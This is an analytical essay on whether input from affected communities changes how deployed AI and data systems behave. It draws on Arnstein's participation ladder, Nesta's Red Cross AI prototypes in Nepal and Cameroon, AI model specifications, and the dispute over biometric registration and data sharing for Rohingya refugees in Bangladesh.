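# Does input from affected communities change how deployed AI behaves?

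## What participation means and how to test whether it changed a system

In technology design, participation means any arrangement that lets affected people influence decisions about a system's purpose, data, design, use or oversight. The affected community is everyone the system serves or makes decisions about. It includes a family on a food-aid list, even if only a clerk uses the software. Aid agencies, governments and AI companies now run workshops, surveys and public votes on how their AI systems should work. Attendance figures show that people took part, but it is harder to establish whether the systems then behaved differently.

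An annual report could list an event as community participation whether or not it changed anything. In a Red Cross project in Nepal and Cameroon, developers removed an input from a model because the community asked them to. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes planning workshops that some cities require before they approve a building project. The experts who run these workshops may disregard whatever the residents tell them.

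Participatory design is older than its use in AI. Scandinavian researchers developed it in the 1970s and 80s to give workers more control over the technology in their workplaces. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) recount in *Power to the People?* that large American companies took up similar methods in the same decades because involving the people who used office products made the products better and cheaper to develop. Those people did not need to gain anything from taking part. AI projects still use participation both to share power and to improve the product, and a project can do one without the other.

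### Arnstein's ladder

The standard way to distinguish kinds of participation comes from American city planning. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) drew largely on Model Cities, a federal programme for poor neighbourhoods where Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation. It ranks participation on eight rungs by how much power citizens have over the result. On the two lowest, manipulation and therapy, officials use meetings to win residents' support or to correct their supposed failings. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, residents hear about the plans, give their opinions or sit on an advisory board, but officials keep the right to decide. Arnstein called all three tokenism. Residents gain decision-making power only from the sixth rung up. They negotiate decisions with officials in a partnership, have the dominant say over a programme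 under delegated power, and run it under citizen control.

Consultation means asking people for their views while the organisation keeps the whole decision. It matters most for AI because most participatory AI projects do no more than that, according to *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023). Arnstein's examples show how it goes wrong. At a meeting in New Haven, officials took a show of hands on each part of a plan they had already drawn up, asking, for example, who was for a health clinic and who was against. An observer likened it to asking who favours motherhood. Elsewhere, survey after survey found that poor mothers wanted small playgrounds above all. One woman, tired of such surveys, complained: "Nothing ever happens with those damned questions." Most of the mothers did not know what else they could have asked for, and Arnstein suspected that they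 would have ranked playgrounds lower had they known that free health insurance was a possibility. The surveys recorded their answers correctly, but whoever drew up the options had already settled most of the result.

Residents in Philadelphia negotiated a partnership with the city. The city had written an application of more than 400 pages for Model Cities money and asked community leaders to endorse it at a hastily called meeting. The leaders threatened a protest, won a couple of weeks to review the text, and wrote their own section on citizen participation, which the city adopted word for word. The residents' organisation got five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, more than $20,000 a month for its own staff and planners, and the power to delay any plan until the city had negotiated with it.

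Still, the rung does not determine whether participation has an effect. In Denver, planners assumed that residents needed lessons in how to shop because local shopkeepers were overcharging them. The residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, which often nobody else nearby would do. Although this was only consultation, a low rung, the planners dropped the lessons and agreed to set up credit institutions. A consultants' report that Arnstein quotes described cities where residents were directly responsible for writing the plans but had too little time and independent technical help to produce anything but very traditional ones. The consultants also found that hardly anyone had thought about how residents would keep their influence once agencies began carrying the plans out.

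The ladder shows clearly who holds power but is a poor guide to what participation achieved. Arnstein acknowledged other simplifications, noting that neither citizens nor officials form a single bloc and that a real ladder might have 150 rungs. For judging AI projects, it helps to use "tokenistic" more narrowly than Arnstein did, to mean participation that has no real chance of changing a decision. By that definition, the New Haven vote was tokenistic and the Denver consultation was not.

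### Participation washing

Sloane and colleagues brought this suspicion into machine learning with the term "participation-washing". They pointed out that people take part in AI in different ways. Some do it as work, often without knowing it, as when someone picks out traffic lights to prove they are human and so labels training data without pay. Others take part in short consultations, and a few have a long-term partnership with the designers that benefits both sides, which the paper calls "participation as justice". *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) compares this range with Arnstein's ladder. A company that calls all of these "participation" can make unpaid labelling sound like partnership.

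Birhane and colleagues apply the term to efforts that organisers mislabel as participation or carry out weakly, and to efforts that use participants' voices for aims the organisers had already set. They trace the pattern to colonial government. In the 1920s, British administrators in Africa ruled through local chiefs, whose authority made Africans appear to take part in foreign rule.

Participation washing is easier to test for when it is defined narrowly, as using a consultation to make a decision look legitimate when people's input did not shape it. Showing this requires evidence that the input had no influence and that the organisation still used the consultation to defend the decision. A workshop that changes nothing wastes people's time, but it is not participation washing if the organisation never uses it this way.

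### What aid agencies have promised

Humanitarian organisations have made firmer promises about participation than most. The Core Humanitarian Standard, for example, sets out nine commitments on what people in a crisis can expect from those who help them. The first is that they can "participate in actions and decisions that affect them". Under the seventh, organisations must use feedback and complaints to improve their programmes and tell communities about any changes that follow. According to CHS Alliance's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 491 organisations have endorsed the standard and 12 donors require or formally request its use. Any organisation may say that it is working towards the standard, but it needs recognised, objective verification to claim that it meets it.

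The other set dates from May 2016, when donors and aid organisations presented the Grand Bargain (2016) at the World Humanitarian Summit in Istanbul. This agreement on how to spend aid money better has a section headed "A participation revolution". The signatories reasoned that agencies need to include affected people in decisions to be certain that aid is relevant, timely and effective. They promised to "build systematic links between feedback and corrective action". Aid organisations also promised that by the end of 2017 every humanitarian response plan would show "analysis and consideration" of what communities had said. This second promise is much easier to keep, because an agency can consider an opinion without acting on it.

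Humanitarian organisations have made slow progress on participation. *Participatory AI for humanitarian innovation*, a 2021 briefing paper from the British innovation foundation Nesta, cites a mapping exercise by the research funder Elrha, which found that only 33 per cent of humanitarian innovation projects and 57 per cent of research projects had consulted members of affected communities while developing an output. According to the summary note of the 2023 Grand Bargain annual meeting, signatories had made less progress on the participation of affected people than in any other area, despite new guidance, tools and policies. *Protecting Progress on Localization* (2026), a post on Oxfam America's policy blog, makes a similar complaint about the treatment of local aid organisations, rather than aid recipients. Hayat Mirshad, who directs the organisation FE-MALE, said that "participation without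 power is just a politer way of excluding us." Local groups now sit in more coordination meetings, but the people who set priorities and allocate money are still mostly at UN agencies and international charities.

### A chain of six links

Birhane and colleagues found no consensus on even a minimum set of standards for judging a participatory exercise. For the narrower question of whether input changed a system, it is enough to trace the input through six steps, from the meeting where people gave it to the system in use, and see how far it gets.

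1. **The organisation asks people.** It matters when it asks and what is still open. A vote among finished options, which some scholars call "pseudo-participation", is a weak start.
2. **It records what they said.** Minutes, transcripts or published results will do, provided they include the objections.
3. **Someone with authority changes a decision.** A documented case of this is decision influence. The best evidence is a plan or policy from before the input and a different one from after it.
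4. **Developers change the system.** They alter its data, code or rules, or staff alter the procedure around it.
5. **The system behaves differently in use.** This is deployed behaviour, what a system does with real people and real cases. A prototype or a simulation does not count.
6. **The change lasts.** It survives the next version, the next contractor and the end of the grant.

The chain starts at the second link when people speak up before anyone asks them, as the Philadelphia residents did. Cancelling a system because people objected to it also counts as a large change in behaviour.

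Even an unbroken chain does not show what the developer would have done without the input. Denver is a convincing case because the planners had a different programme in mind and gave it up. In Philadelphia, one can compare the city's draft with the residents' text. If New Haven had gone on to build its health clinic, the show of hands would not have explained why, because the clinic was already in the plan. Input that prevailed against the developer's wishes is therefore much better evidence of influence than input that agreed with them. Records of what the developer wanted beforehand are not always available, and without them one can say only that the change followed the consultation.

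Birhane and colleagues point out that much of the good participation does, such as building knowledge or a sense of empowerment, is gradual and hard to measure, so a blunt measure can make it look like wasted money. This is a fair objection to judging participation as a whole by the chain. A workshop that doesn't change a model may still teach residents enough to oppose the next one. But when an organisation says that public input made its AI fairer or safer, it is making a claim about the AI, so the later links are the ones to check.

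An invented case shows how a project's early links can hold while later ones fail. An aid agency builds a model that ranks 5,000 households for cash grants after a flood. The model treats a metal roof as a sign of wealth. At three workshops, residents object that after the last flood a charity gave metal roofs to the poorest families first. The agency records the objection, the programme manager orders the roof data removed, and the developers delete it and retrain the model. So far, four links have held. But the model also uses a wealth estimate from satellite images, which depends heavily on how brightly roofs reflect the sun. The new ranking puts nearly the same families at the bottom. Families with metal roofs still get no cash, although the agency can truthfully report that it removed an input at the community's request.

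Suppose the developers notice this and drop the satellite estimate too. 400 of those families move up far enough to be paid, and the fifth link holds. A year later, a new contractor reinstalls the model from its standard package, which restores both inputs, and the sixth link fails. Or suppose someone finds an email from a month before the first workshop, in which the developers call the two inputs unreliable and schedule their removal. Then nothing the residents said caused the payments.

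### When the thing that changes is a document

A ranking model does one job for one set of people, while general-purpose AI models answer millions of people on almost any subject. The public input that developers gather for these models tends to concern a model specification, which is the developer's written statement of how its models should behave. OpenAI calls its specification the Model Spec, and its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the document as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". Anthropic calls its document a constitution and uses the principles in it to train and guide its Claude models.

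Adding a sentence to such a document is a changed decision, which is the third link. The fourth link requires the developer to train a model on that sentence. TechInformed's *Anthropic unveils new constitution to guide Claude’s behaviour* reports that Claude uses the constitution to generate examples that help it learn the text, conversations in which the text is relevant, answers that fit it, and rankings of possible answers. Anthropic then trains future models on this material. Until then, people are still talking to a model that learned from the old wording.

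Training can also fail to produce the intended behaviour. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (January 2026 version) says that it "directly shapes Claude's behavior" but that the behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". Anthropic said it published the document partly so that readers could tell intended behaviours from unintended ones. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* reported in 2025 that OpenAI uses sets of prompts and scenarios to test how closely its models follow the Model Spec.

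The counterfactual question also applies to documents. A developer may write down a rule that its models already follow, and the public can then get credit for an edit that had no effect on the models' behavior. Testing whether an edit had an effect requires putting the same questions about its subject to the model in public use before the edit and to the model that replaced it. It also requires some way to rule out the effects of anything else the developer changed in between.

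## Red Cross tools in Nepal and Cameroon

The Red Cross project that dropped a model input at a community's request ran from April 2021 to May 2022. Nesta carried it out with the Red Cross societies of Nepal and Cameroon, Newcastle University and the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC), funded by a grant from the UK Humanitarian Innovation Hub. The partners built one prototype in each country. The tool in Nepal predicts which relief items a household will need after a flood, and the one in Cameroon helps volunteers answer rumours about COVID-19. The partners published their code, so readers can check whether the software reflects what people said.

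Nesta's *Localising AI for crisis response*, the main report on the project, classes the participation as "collaboration", one level below co-creation. The partners had wanted to share design decisions equally, but the local organisations usually carried out projects that others had planned, and changing those roles took time. Long contract negotiations and pandemic travel restrictions also made equal sharing harder.

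### Predicting relief needs in Nepal

After a disaster, the Nepal Red Cross hands out standard packages of non-food relief items (NFRIs). A typical family package includes a tarpaulin, a blanket, clothing and cloth, utensils, a bucket and rope, according to the project's code repository (Nesta, 2022). The existing process treats every item as essential. Aid recipients had complained for several years that the packages did not always meet their needs. These complaints shaped the project before anyone held a workshop, because the Nepal Red Cross team chose this as the problem to work on.

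To gather data for the tool, called NFRI-Predict, Red Cross volunteers surveyed 3,265 people in two flood-prone districts, Sindhupalchok in the hills and Mahottari on the plains. The respondents came from randomly chosen households, and half were women. They first described their household, then imagined a new flood and rated how important each of 22 relief items would be. Finally, they suggested items missing from the list.

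Nesta's data scientists used the first two parts of the survey to train two models, one for shelter and clothing and one for health and sanitation. Both use logistic regression, which gives each characteristic of a household a weight, adds up the weights and turns the total into a probability. Nesta chose this method because people can see fairly easily how it reaches a result. A Red Cross employee enters a household's details on a web page and gets a probability for each item, such as 0.8 for a blanket and 0.6 for soap. The employee can also compare households on a chart. The Red Cross could use these predictions to stock warehouses before a flood, to decide what to send before anyone has assessed the damage, or to ration scarce supplies.

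The models did not use the third part of the survey, which Nesta analysed separately for the Red Cross. NFRI-Predict can therefore rank only the items the Red Cross already distributes. The mothers who told Arnstein's surveyors that they wanted playgrounds faced a similar limit, although the households in Nepal could add to the list. The Red Cross could have acted on the households' suggestions without any model.

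### Why removing ethnicity may have changed little

Ethnicity was originally one of the inputs. Nesta and the Red Cross held design workshops in Kathmandu and in the districts, where just over 30 people attended each one, and asked participants which inputs mattered most. Nesta then removed ethnicity "due to local preferences". The final models use seven inputs:

- the number of people in the household
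- the percentage of them who are not male
- whether there is a child under five
- the proportion of members who earn an income
- whether anyone has a health difficulty
- whether the household is in Sindhupalchok or Mahottari
- the material of the house

*Local communities should be part of designing humanitarian AI*, by Peach and Berditchevskaia, who led the work at Nesta, credits "community workshops" with the removal of ethnicity. But the district workshops brought together Red Cross staff and volunteers, local officials and residents, some of whom had never received relief items. Any of them may have raised the objection to ethnicity.

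This is a documented case of decision influence. The developers had included ethnicity as an input, people objected, and the published list of inputs no longer contains it. The first four of the six links in the chain hold. A screenshot of the prototype in the main report still has a box for ethnicity, but it may date from before the change.

Nesta reported that the algorithm without ethnicity had "equivalent accuracy", which suggests that following the community's wishes did not make the tool worse. However, removing ethnicity may not have changed the predictions much. Nesta's summary of the finding doesn't include scores from before and after the removal, or the number of households whose predictions changed. The tool had not yet allocated any aid, so there was no effect on allocations to measure.

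Other inputs may have served as proxies, or stand-ins, for ethnicity, as the satellite estimate did for metal roofs in the invented flood case. If most members of an ethnic group live in one district, a model can partly infer ethnicity from the district, and house material may add to this if communities build differently.

To illustrate the effect with invented figures, suppose that 40 per cent of households in group A call a sari essential, compared with 80 per cent of all other households. Half the households surveyed are in Sindhupalchok, where 90 per cent belong to group A, and half are in Mahottari, where none do. The developers remove ethnicity and retrain the model, leaving the district as its only input.

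| Households | Share of survey | Prediction with ethnicity | Prediction without ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A in Sindhupalchok | 45% | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Others in Sindhupalchok | 5% | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Others in Mahottari | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The prediction hardly changes for group A, but it changes a lot for their neighbours from other groups. If the tool counts anything above 0.5 as essential, its accuracy for these neighbours falls from 80 to 20 per cent. Because there are so few of them, accuracy across the whole survey falls only from 71 to 68 per cent, which a developer might reasonably call equivalent.

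Nesta's tests suggest that district and ethnicity did overlap in the real survey. The team ran a bias audit, scoring the models separately by ethnic group, gender and location, and found that they predicted clothing preferences worse for two ethnic groups who live mostly in Sindhupalchok. Finding out whether removing ethnicity caused this gap would require running the same audit on a version that still used it. The team could find the gap only because the survey had recorded ethnicity, so developers who remove such an input from a model have good reason to keep it in their test data.

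People may object to an ethnicity question for reasons unrelated to accuracy. A family may not want to state its ethnicity to get a blanket, or may fear that officials will use the answer to favour their own group. Removing the question would meet these objections even if every prediction stayed the same and the family got the same aid.

### What the Nepal scores measured

Nesta tested the models on survey answers that it had kept out of the training data. It used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Precision is the share of items the model called essential that the household had also called essential. Recall is the share of the household's essential items that the model identified. The health and sanitation model scored 0.91, and the shelter and clothing model scored 0.86.

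Many respondents had rated most of the items essential, which makes high scores like these easier to reach. If households had rated 84 per cent of all items essential, a model that ignored the household and labelled every item essential would have a precision of 0.84, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.91. Removing any input from that model would not lower its score. "Equivalent accuracy" is therefore weak evidence about what ethnicity had contributed.

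Nesta recognised part of this problem. Its models identified essential items well but were poor at identifying items that a household did not need. Nesta considered this the less harmful kind of error because the Red Cross already treats everything as essential. That is fair with regard to safety, but people had complained about packages that did not suit them, and a tool that labels nearly every item essential gives the Red Cross little reason to change what it packs. The models' probabilities might still be useful for ranking items when supplies are short. Nesta recommended trying other kinds of model before anyone put the tool into operation.

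Another request, from Red Cross staff in Mustang, a mountain district outside the survey, would probably have changed the predictions more than removing ethnicity did. After trying the prototype at an evaluation workshop, the staff rated it above their current process but said they would use it only if the developers retrained it on data from their own district. The model has only two possible locations, so staff would have had to enter a house in the high mountains as if it stood in the hills of Sindhupalchok or on the plains of Mahottari. Nesta named a mountain district as a priority for future surveys, but the request went no further during the project. Meeting it would have required volunteers and money for a new survey, whereas ethnicity could be removed quickly by deleting a column of data.

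### Answering rumours in Cameroon

Red Cross volunteers in Cameroon were recording what people said about COVID-19 on photocopied forms, which Red Cross staff then typed up and sent to an IFRC platform. Volunteers found this slow and costly. Report and Respond, a French-language text-message tool, would let a volunteer get an answer while still talking to the person who had repeated a rumour.

The volunteer texts the rumour to the tool, where a classification model matches it to one of eight categories that the Cameroon Red Cross had chosen as priorities. These include the beliefs that the epidemic is over and that some people are making money from the disease. The tool then sends back a response that Red Cross staff have prepared for that category. A second model groups new rumours by similarity, so that staff can notice an emerging one and write a response. Since staff write the responses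 in advance, the main risk is that the model puts a rumour in the wrong category and the volunteer passes on a response meant for a different one.

In Cameroon, the project worked with Red Cross volunteers and staff. The residents whose rumours the volunteers would answer did not attend the workshops, and contributed only through comments the Red Cross had already collected from them. By the definition of an affected community, Cameroon is therefore a weaker example of community input than Nepal, regardless of what the participants achieved.

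Five staff members changed the training data by checking 530 comments from the IFRC's records. At least two reviewers judged 130 of them to have the wrong label, and Nesta used the other 400 to train the model. Eleven volunteers did a simpler version of the task on their phones after a short briefing. The team inspected 50 of the comments the volunteers had labelled and found that 40 had the wrong label, so Nesta left the volunteers' labels out of the model. Red Cross staff suspected that the volunteers had been bored or frustrated by technical problems, and Nesta thought they might have misunderstood the purpose. Discarding the labels was the right decision, and the errors were mostly the fault of the exercise's design.

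The best-known result from Cameroon is a "blindspot" in the classification model. Five members of the Red Cross communications team each made up one to three new rumours per category, to test the model on language closer to what people really say. The F1 score fell to 0.75, from 0.86 on the original test data from Cameroon. Some of the new rumours belonged to more than one category, and the model performed poorly at giving them more than one label. For example, a volunteer who texted in a rumour that the epidemic is over and that officials are hiding this to keep the aid money might get an answer to only half of it.

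Peach and Berditchevskaia wrote that volunteers had identified the blind spot, but the main report, which describes the exercise in detail, attributes the discovery to staff. The difference matters when people cite the case as evidence for community participation, because the staff were professionals testing a tool for their own organisation. Any good tester might have found the same fault, although it helped the staff to know how such rumours sound.

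The developers traced the fault to the training data. The model could in principle assign several labels to a comment, but the data contained too few examples for it to learn when to do so. Fixing this would have required more training on such comments. Staff considered the ability important, and Nesta made it a priority for the next version. The staff's discovery therefore changed the plan for a future model but did not change the existing one.

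The model had other weaknesses. It correctly classified 91.7 per cent of rumours that people were profiting from the disease, but only 58 per cent of those about whether the disease exists. It scored 0.74 on comments from the Democratic Republic of Congo. In some categories, it was also worse at classifying comments from men. The team could not check for differences by age or location because the IFRC's records of both had too many gaps.

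### Whether people trusted the tools

Nesta also asked Red Cross staff and volunteers to compare each tool with the way they already worked. Small groups imagined using the tool and scored it from 1 to 5 on several criteria. They did not use either tool in a real crisis.

| | NFRI-Predict, Nepal | Report and Respond, Cameroon |
|---|---|---|
| Who scored it | 22 staff in Kathmandu, in eight groups | 17 volunteers, in six groups |
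| Speed | Five of eight groups expected faster distribution | Six of six groups rated it above the current process |
| Meeting people's needs | Six of eight groups rated it above the current process | Five of six groups thought it would help |
| Trust | Most rated it above the current process | Five of six groups rated it equal or higher |

These scores are favourable forecasts by people who would use the tools. The table doesn't measure whether families got better packages or residents got better answers. In Nepal, staff in Kathmandu gave a score for meeting the needs of the most vulnerable, although no vulnerable household had received anything.

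Nesta concluded that its methods could help to increase trust in AI tools, but that more research was needed to find out which factors were responsible. Developers had not built a version of either tool without participation, so there was nothing to compare the tools with. People may have trusted them because local people had helped to make them, or simply because text messages seemed better than photocopied forms. In Nepal, frontline staff did say that local involvement and local data made them trust the technology more, as long as it was not the only basis for a decision.

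Even if participation increased trust, that is not always good, because participation can make people more confident in a model without making it more accurate. A Red Cross employee in Mustang said of the Nepal tool that "it gives the true and correct information so we trust it". The employee's reason was that aid recipients and others had been involved, but the survey had not covered Mustang. In Cameroon, all 24 volunteers at the evaluation workshops, including those who did not fully understand how the tool worked, agreed that they should trust computers to help them understand community feedback.

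Participants were sometimes less cautious than the developers. In both countries, they were willing to use a "good enough" tool, even beyond its intended scope, as long as it improved on what they had. This is sensible when the current process works badly, but it creates a conflict for developers, because following local wishes could mean releasing a model they consider unready.

### After the prototypes

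The project's plan did not include deployment. Nesta gave the Nepal Red Cross a prototype with a technical specification for building the full tool. In Cameroon, the team had tested parts of the process separately but had not put together the routines staff would need to run it. The Cameroon Red Cross also had no permanent staff who could develop or maintain AI models, and no digital systems for maintaining the data.

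Elrha's *Collective Crisis Intelligence for Frontline Responders*, the funder's page on the project, lists it as closed and describes both tools as prototypes. Neither this page nor Nesta's report and repository records a Red Cross society using either tool in a real response. A local branch could have tried one without publishing anything, but there is no evidence for the fifth link, a change in deployed behaviour, and therefore no known change for the sixth link to preserve.

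The project did influence Nesta's later work. Nesta reported on later discussions in which recent earthquake survivors weighed up a damage-assessment tool, and it cited the project as evidence that communities can take part in complex decisions about technology. The project supports that claim well, but the two prototypes could not show whether such participation improves aid.

By late 2024, Nesta was trying to get tools like these adopted more widely. Nesta's *AI can change the humanitarian sector* says that competition between agencies, a lack of capacity to use AI responsibly and the failure of innovations to spread have "seriously limited" their use. It proposes an accelerator programme in the Philippines in which aid organisations would choose a problem together and promise in advance to adopt the result if it met criteria they had agreed. Nineteen networks, representing more than 1,600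 organisations, had signed up, but Nesta was still looking for funders for the first trial.

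## Biometric registration of Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh

Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh went on strike to have their ethnicity printed on an identity card, whereas people at the Red Cross project's workshops in Nepal wanted ethnicity left out of a prototype. The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim people from Rakhine State in western Myanmar, whose government effectively denies them citizenship. More than 700,000 of them fled to Bangladesh in 2017 to escape a violent crackdown by Myanmar's security forces. In June 2018, the Bangladesh government and UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, began registering the refugees with fingerprints and iris scans.

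This identity system only checks whether the person at the counter matches a stored record. It isn't a learning model and doesn't predict a family's needs, but it is relevant here because the six links apply to any system that affects people. Hundreds of thousands of people also depended on it, whereas the Red Cross tools stayed prototypes. The refugees told the authorities clearly what they wanted but had little influence on the result.

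### What the agencies collected and why

Bangladesh had already registered the new arrivals in 2017, taking their biometrics and issuing white cards. UNHCR had helped a government commission count families, who received yellow cards. In November 2017, Bangladesh signed a repatriation agreement with Myanmar that required lists of possible returnees. An independent evaluation of UNHCR's emergency response, quoted in Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021), noted that these lists needed more detail about families and places of origin than the government had. UNHCR signed a data-sharing agreement with Bangladesh in January 2018, and the joint registration began five months later.

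At the registration centres, staff asked about each family's members, home in Myanmar and relatives overseas. They took photographs, fingerprints and iris scans of everyone over 12. Each of these people then received a plastic "smart card" that replaced the white and yellow cards. According to UNHCR's *Over 250,000 Rohingya refugees get identity documents, for many a first*, the card shows a photo, the holder's name, date and place of birth, and Myanmar as the country of origin, in English and Bengali. UNHCR also persuaded the government to add a written commitment that nobody should forcibly return the holder.

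When it announced the launch of the registration exercise, UNHCR (2018) said that a single database would help with protection, aid and "ultimately solutions", and help preserve the refugees' right to go home voluntarily. From the start, the agencies also wanted to remove duplicate records and speed up distributions. Refugees needed the card for food, health care and other essential services. According to UNHCR's *More than half a million Rohingya refugees receive identity documents* (2019), the agency began checking fingerprints or irises when it handed out aid in the summer of 2019, first in one settlement and then in others.

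Some refugees were glad to have the card. For many it was their first identity document, and it linked them officially to Myanmar. "We want documents for Rohingyas. This is our document," said Nasima Aktar in UNHCR's *Registration gives many Rohingya refugees identification for the first time* (2019).

### The strike of November 2018

Many others associated registration with persecution. In Myanmar, officials and soldiers had come to their villages each year to photograph families and list their members, and anyone who was absent put the rest of the family at risk. Global Voices' *For Rohingya refugees, ID systems have brought coercion, violence and denial* (2020) describes a refugee called Taslima, who had paid fines of 500,000 kyats (about $350) because her husband and brother-in-law missed the 2016 count. Myanmar had also pressed the Rohingya to accept National Verification Cards, which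 marked them as foreigners. In early 2018, Myanmar's social welfare minister visited the camps in Bangladesh and recommended the cards to people who might return.

On 26 November 2018, Rohingya leaders called a three-day strike. Shops closed in most of the camps, and teachers, health workers and aid agency volunteers stayed at home. Eleven days earlier, Bangladesh had tried to start sending people back to Myanmar. The strikers wanted the word "Rohingya" on their identity cards, which called them "Forcibly Displaced Myanmar Nationals". They also wanted UNHCR to stop collecting biometric data and to withhold from Myanmar the data it already had. Radio Free Asia's *Rohingya Refugees Protest, Strike Against Smart ID Cards Issued in Bangladesh Camps* reports their fear that Myanmar would use the data to label them as members of ARSA, a Rohingya armed group, or as "Bengali foreigners".

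The strikers also complained that nobody had consulted them about the card, the repatriation plan or UNHCR's agreement with Myanmar. Donors and aid organisations had promised a "participation revolution" two years earlier.

There were also reports of force. Fortify Rights' *Refugees fear forced returns to Myanmar amidst threats, physical assault* reports that Bangladeshi officers hit and threatened 18 camp leaders at a meeting on 1 November to make them tell their blocks to accept the cards. In October, several women had recorded videos describing beatings by camp authorities, and a Rohingya activist showed these to Bangladesh's foreign secretary as evidence that officials were beating people who refused the card. The office of the government's refugee commissioner, Abul Kalam, denied the violence. According to The Irrawaddy, the strikers' statement asked UNHCR to stop barricading refugees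 inside one camp for refusing the cards.

UNHCR's spokesperson, Firas Al-Khateeb, told Asia Times that "refugees are consulted regularly" and that the exercise was "not linked to repatriation". Kalam said the strikers had misunderstood, because the cards were for use inside Bangladesh and had "nothing to do with Myanmar authorities". He saw no need to print the word "Rohingya" on them. The Daily Star reported that another UNHCR spokesperson, Caroline Gluck, described community meetings held to dispel "false rumours" of a link to repatriation. These meetings fit Arnstein's "informing" rung, because officials had already made the decision and were there to correct refugees' beliefs about it.

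### What changed after the strike

The strike ended on its first day, after the government and UNHCR agreed to talks. In January 2019, Asia Times called the protest the Rohingya leaders' most successful so far and wrongly reported that the cards now listed ethnicity. Global Voices reported a year later that the name "Rohingya" was still missing from the card. The protesters' leader could say that the registration process would include the name because it had been a field in the database since 2017, but this was not a change.

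UNHCR had a serious reason for leaving the name "Rohingya" off the cards. Internews' *Flying News* (2018), a rumour-tracking bulletin, gave the official answer that UNHCR had registered refugees in more than 110 countries and never printed ethnicity on a card, because it is sensitive information. The Engine Room's *Understanding the Lived Effects of Digital ID* explains that this practice grew out of past tragedies. The Rohingya feared a different danger, that Myanmar would keep denying that they existed as a people. The agencies applied the standard rule even though it did not address that fear.

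Myanmar's government also disliked the wording, and had better access than the refugees to the people who could change it. In August 2018, during a weekend of ministerial talks, Bangladesh agreed to replace "Myanmar nationals" with "displaced persons from Rakhine state", according to Radio Free Asia's *Bangladesh Agrees to Remove 'Myanmar National' From Rohingya ID Cards*. Bangladesh does not seem to have done so, since the cards still had the old wording when the refugees went on strike.

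The strikers' demand that the authorities prevent registration data from reaching Myanmar fared worse. UNHCR later told Human Rights Watch that the lists Bangladesh sent to Myanmar from 2019 onwards, after the strikers had objected, used data from the joint registration.

| What the strikers wanted | What the authorities answered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| "Rohingya" on the card | It was unnecessary and against UNHCR's practice | The name was still missing in February 2020 |
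| No data for Myanmar | The card had nothing to do with Myanmar, or sharing would need consent | Bangladesh sent Myanmar lists based on the data from 2019 |
| An end to biometric collection | The card was a government requirement | The agencies had registered over 500,000 people by August 2019 |
| Consultation | Refugees already had regular consultations, and there would be talks | Officials met refugees to explain the benefits and answer questions |

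Official explanations varied, but they didn't improve steadily. In September 2018, a UNHCR officer said on a Rohingya radio show that the card had no association with repatriation, but also that Bangladesh would tell Myanmar who people were and which village they came from. In November, the agency told the strikers that the exercise was not linked to repatriation. In December, the Internews bulletin told refugees that Bangladesh might share some of their information with Myanmar, but only with their consent. By May 2019, UNHCR was describing the registration as a way to safeguard the right to return. These statements are consistent if "repatriation" means only the journey home and not the checks on who may make it. UNHCR later drew this distinction, but few radio listeners in the camps would have guessed it.

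UNHCR could act on refugees' input when less was at stake. UNHCR's *Operational Update* (2018), covering the last two weeks of December, reports that the agency was about to install solar street lights at places identified in community consultations. The update also reports that the authorities had met refugees to tell them the smart card was a government requirement.

### The dispute over consent

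For its investigation of the registration, Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees and 20 aid workers, analysts, activists, journalists and lawyers between September 2020 and March 2021. By then, Bangladesh had sent Myanmar at least 830,000 names, with biometric and other data for each person, and Myanmar had agreed to let about 42,000 people return.

Of the 24 refugees, 23 said that UNHCR staff had told them to register for the card to get aid, and had not mentioned sharing data with Myanmar. Three of them heard about a possible use for repatriation only after they had given their data. The receipt that staff printed for each family had a yes-or-no box for sharing data with Myanmar, but it was in English, which only three of the 24 could read. One of those three noticed on his way home that someone had marked "yes" without asking him.

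The remaining refugee said a field officer did ask for his consent. He said he agreed because he needed the card and did not think he would get it if he refused.

Twenty-one of the interviewees later learned that Myanmar had cleared them for return, and all 21 went into hiding in other camps. Bangladesh had not forced anyone back by the time Human Rights Watch published its findings, but it had forcibly returned Rohingya in the 1970s and 1990s.

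UNHCR rejected the main findings. In its *Statement on refugee registration and data collection in Bangladesh* (2021), the agency said that staff had counselled families in their own languages and asked about sharing data with Myanmar separately from aid. It also said that staff had confirmed each family's consent at least twice before taking a signature, and that families who refused received the same services as others. UNHCR told Human Rights Watch that its monitoring had found no harm from the data sharing, though it accepted that a fuller explanation might have helped some refugees.

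The agency also had a substantive argument for sharing the data. If Myanmar confirmed that refugees had lived there, they would have a stronger claim to return. Most Rohingya have no official papers to prove this, and a government that wants to keep them out can use that against them. Many refugees did want to go home once it was safe.

Neither side's evidence shows how many people gave real consent. The interviewees were far from typical, because 21 of the 24 were on Myanmar's approved list, compared with about 5 per cent of everyone whose name Bangladesh had submitted. Their accounts show that the procedure failed for some families, but not how often. The box on the receipt supports UNHCR's claim that there was a separate question, but a clerk could tick it without asking the question. UNHCR said that the vast majority had consented but did not say how many had refused.

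That missing number matters because the lists held 830,000 names, about 94 per cent of the 880,000 refugees UNHCR counted in Bangladesh in June 2021. The two totals may not cover exactly the same people, but the lists appear to have left out only a small share of refugees. Either very few families refused, or Bangladesh submitted the names of some that did, which it could have done using its own 2017 registration.

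UNHCR's policy requires a data protection impact assessment, a study of possible harms, before any risky data-sharing arrangement. Its staff acknowledged that they had not done a "full-fledged" one, although they had done several smaller risk assessments. The independent evaluation, published in December 2018, came too late to replace the missing assessment. It found that UNHCR had seen the joint registration as a chance to give the Rohingya "durable documentation" for a possible return. Human Rights Watch recommended that UNHCR investigate the 2018 data collection and that independently supervised teams assess such projects in future.

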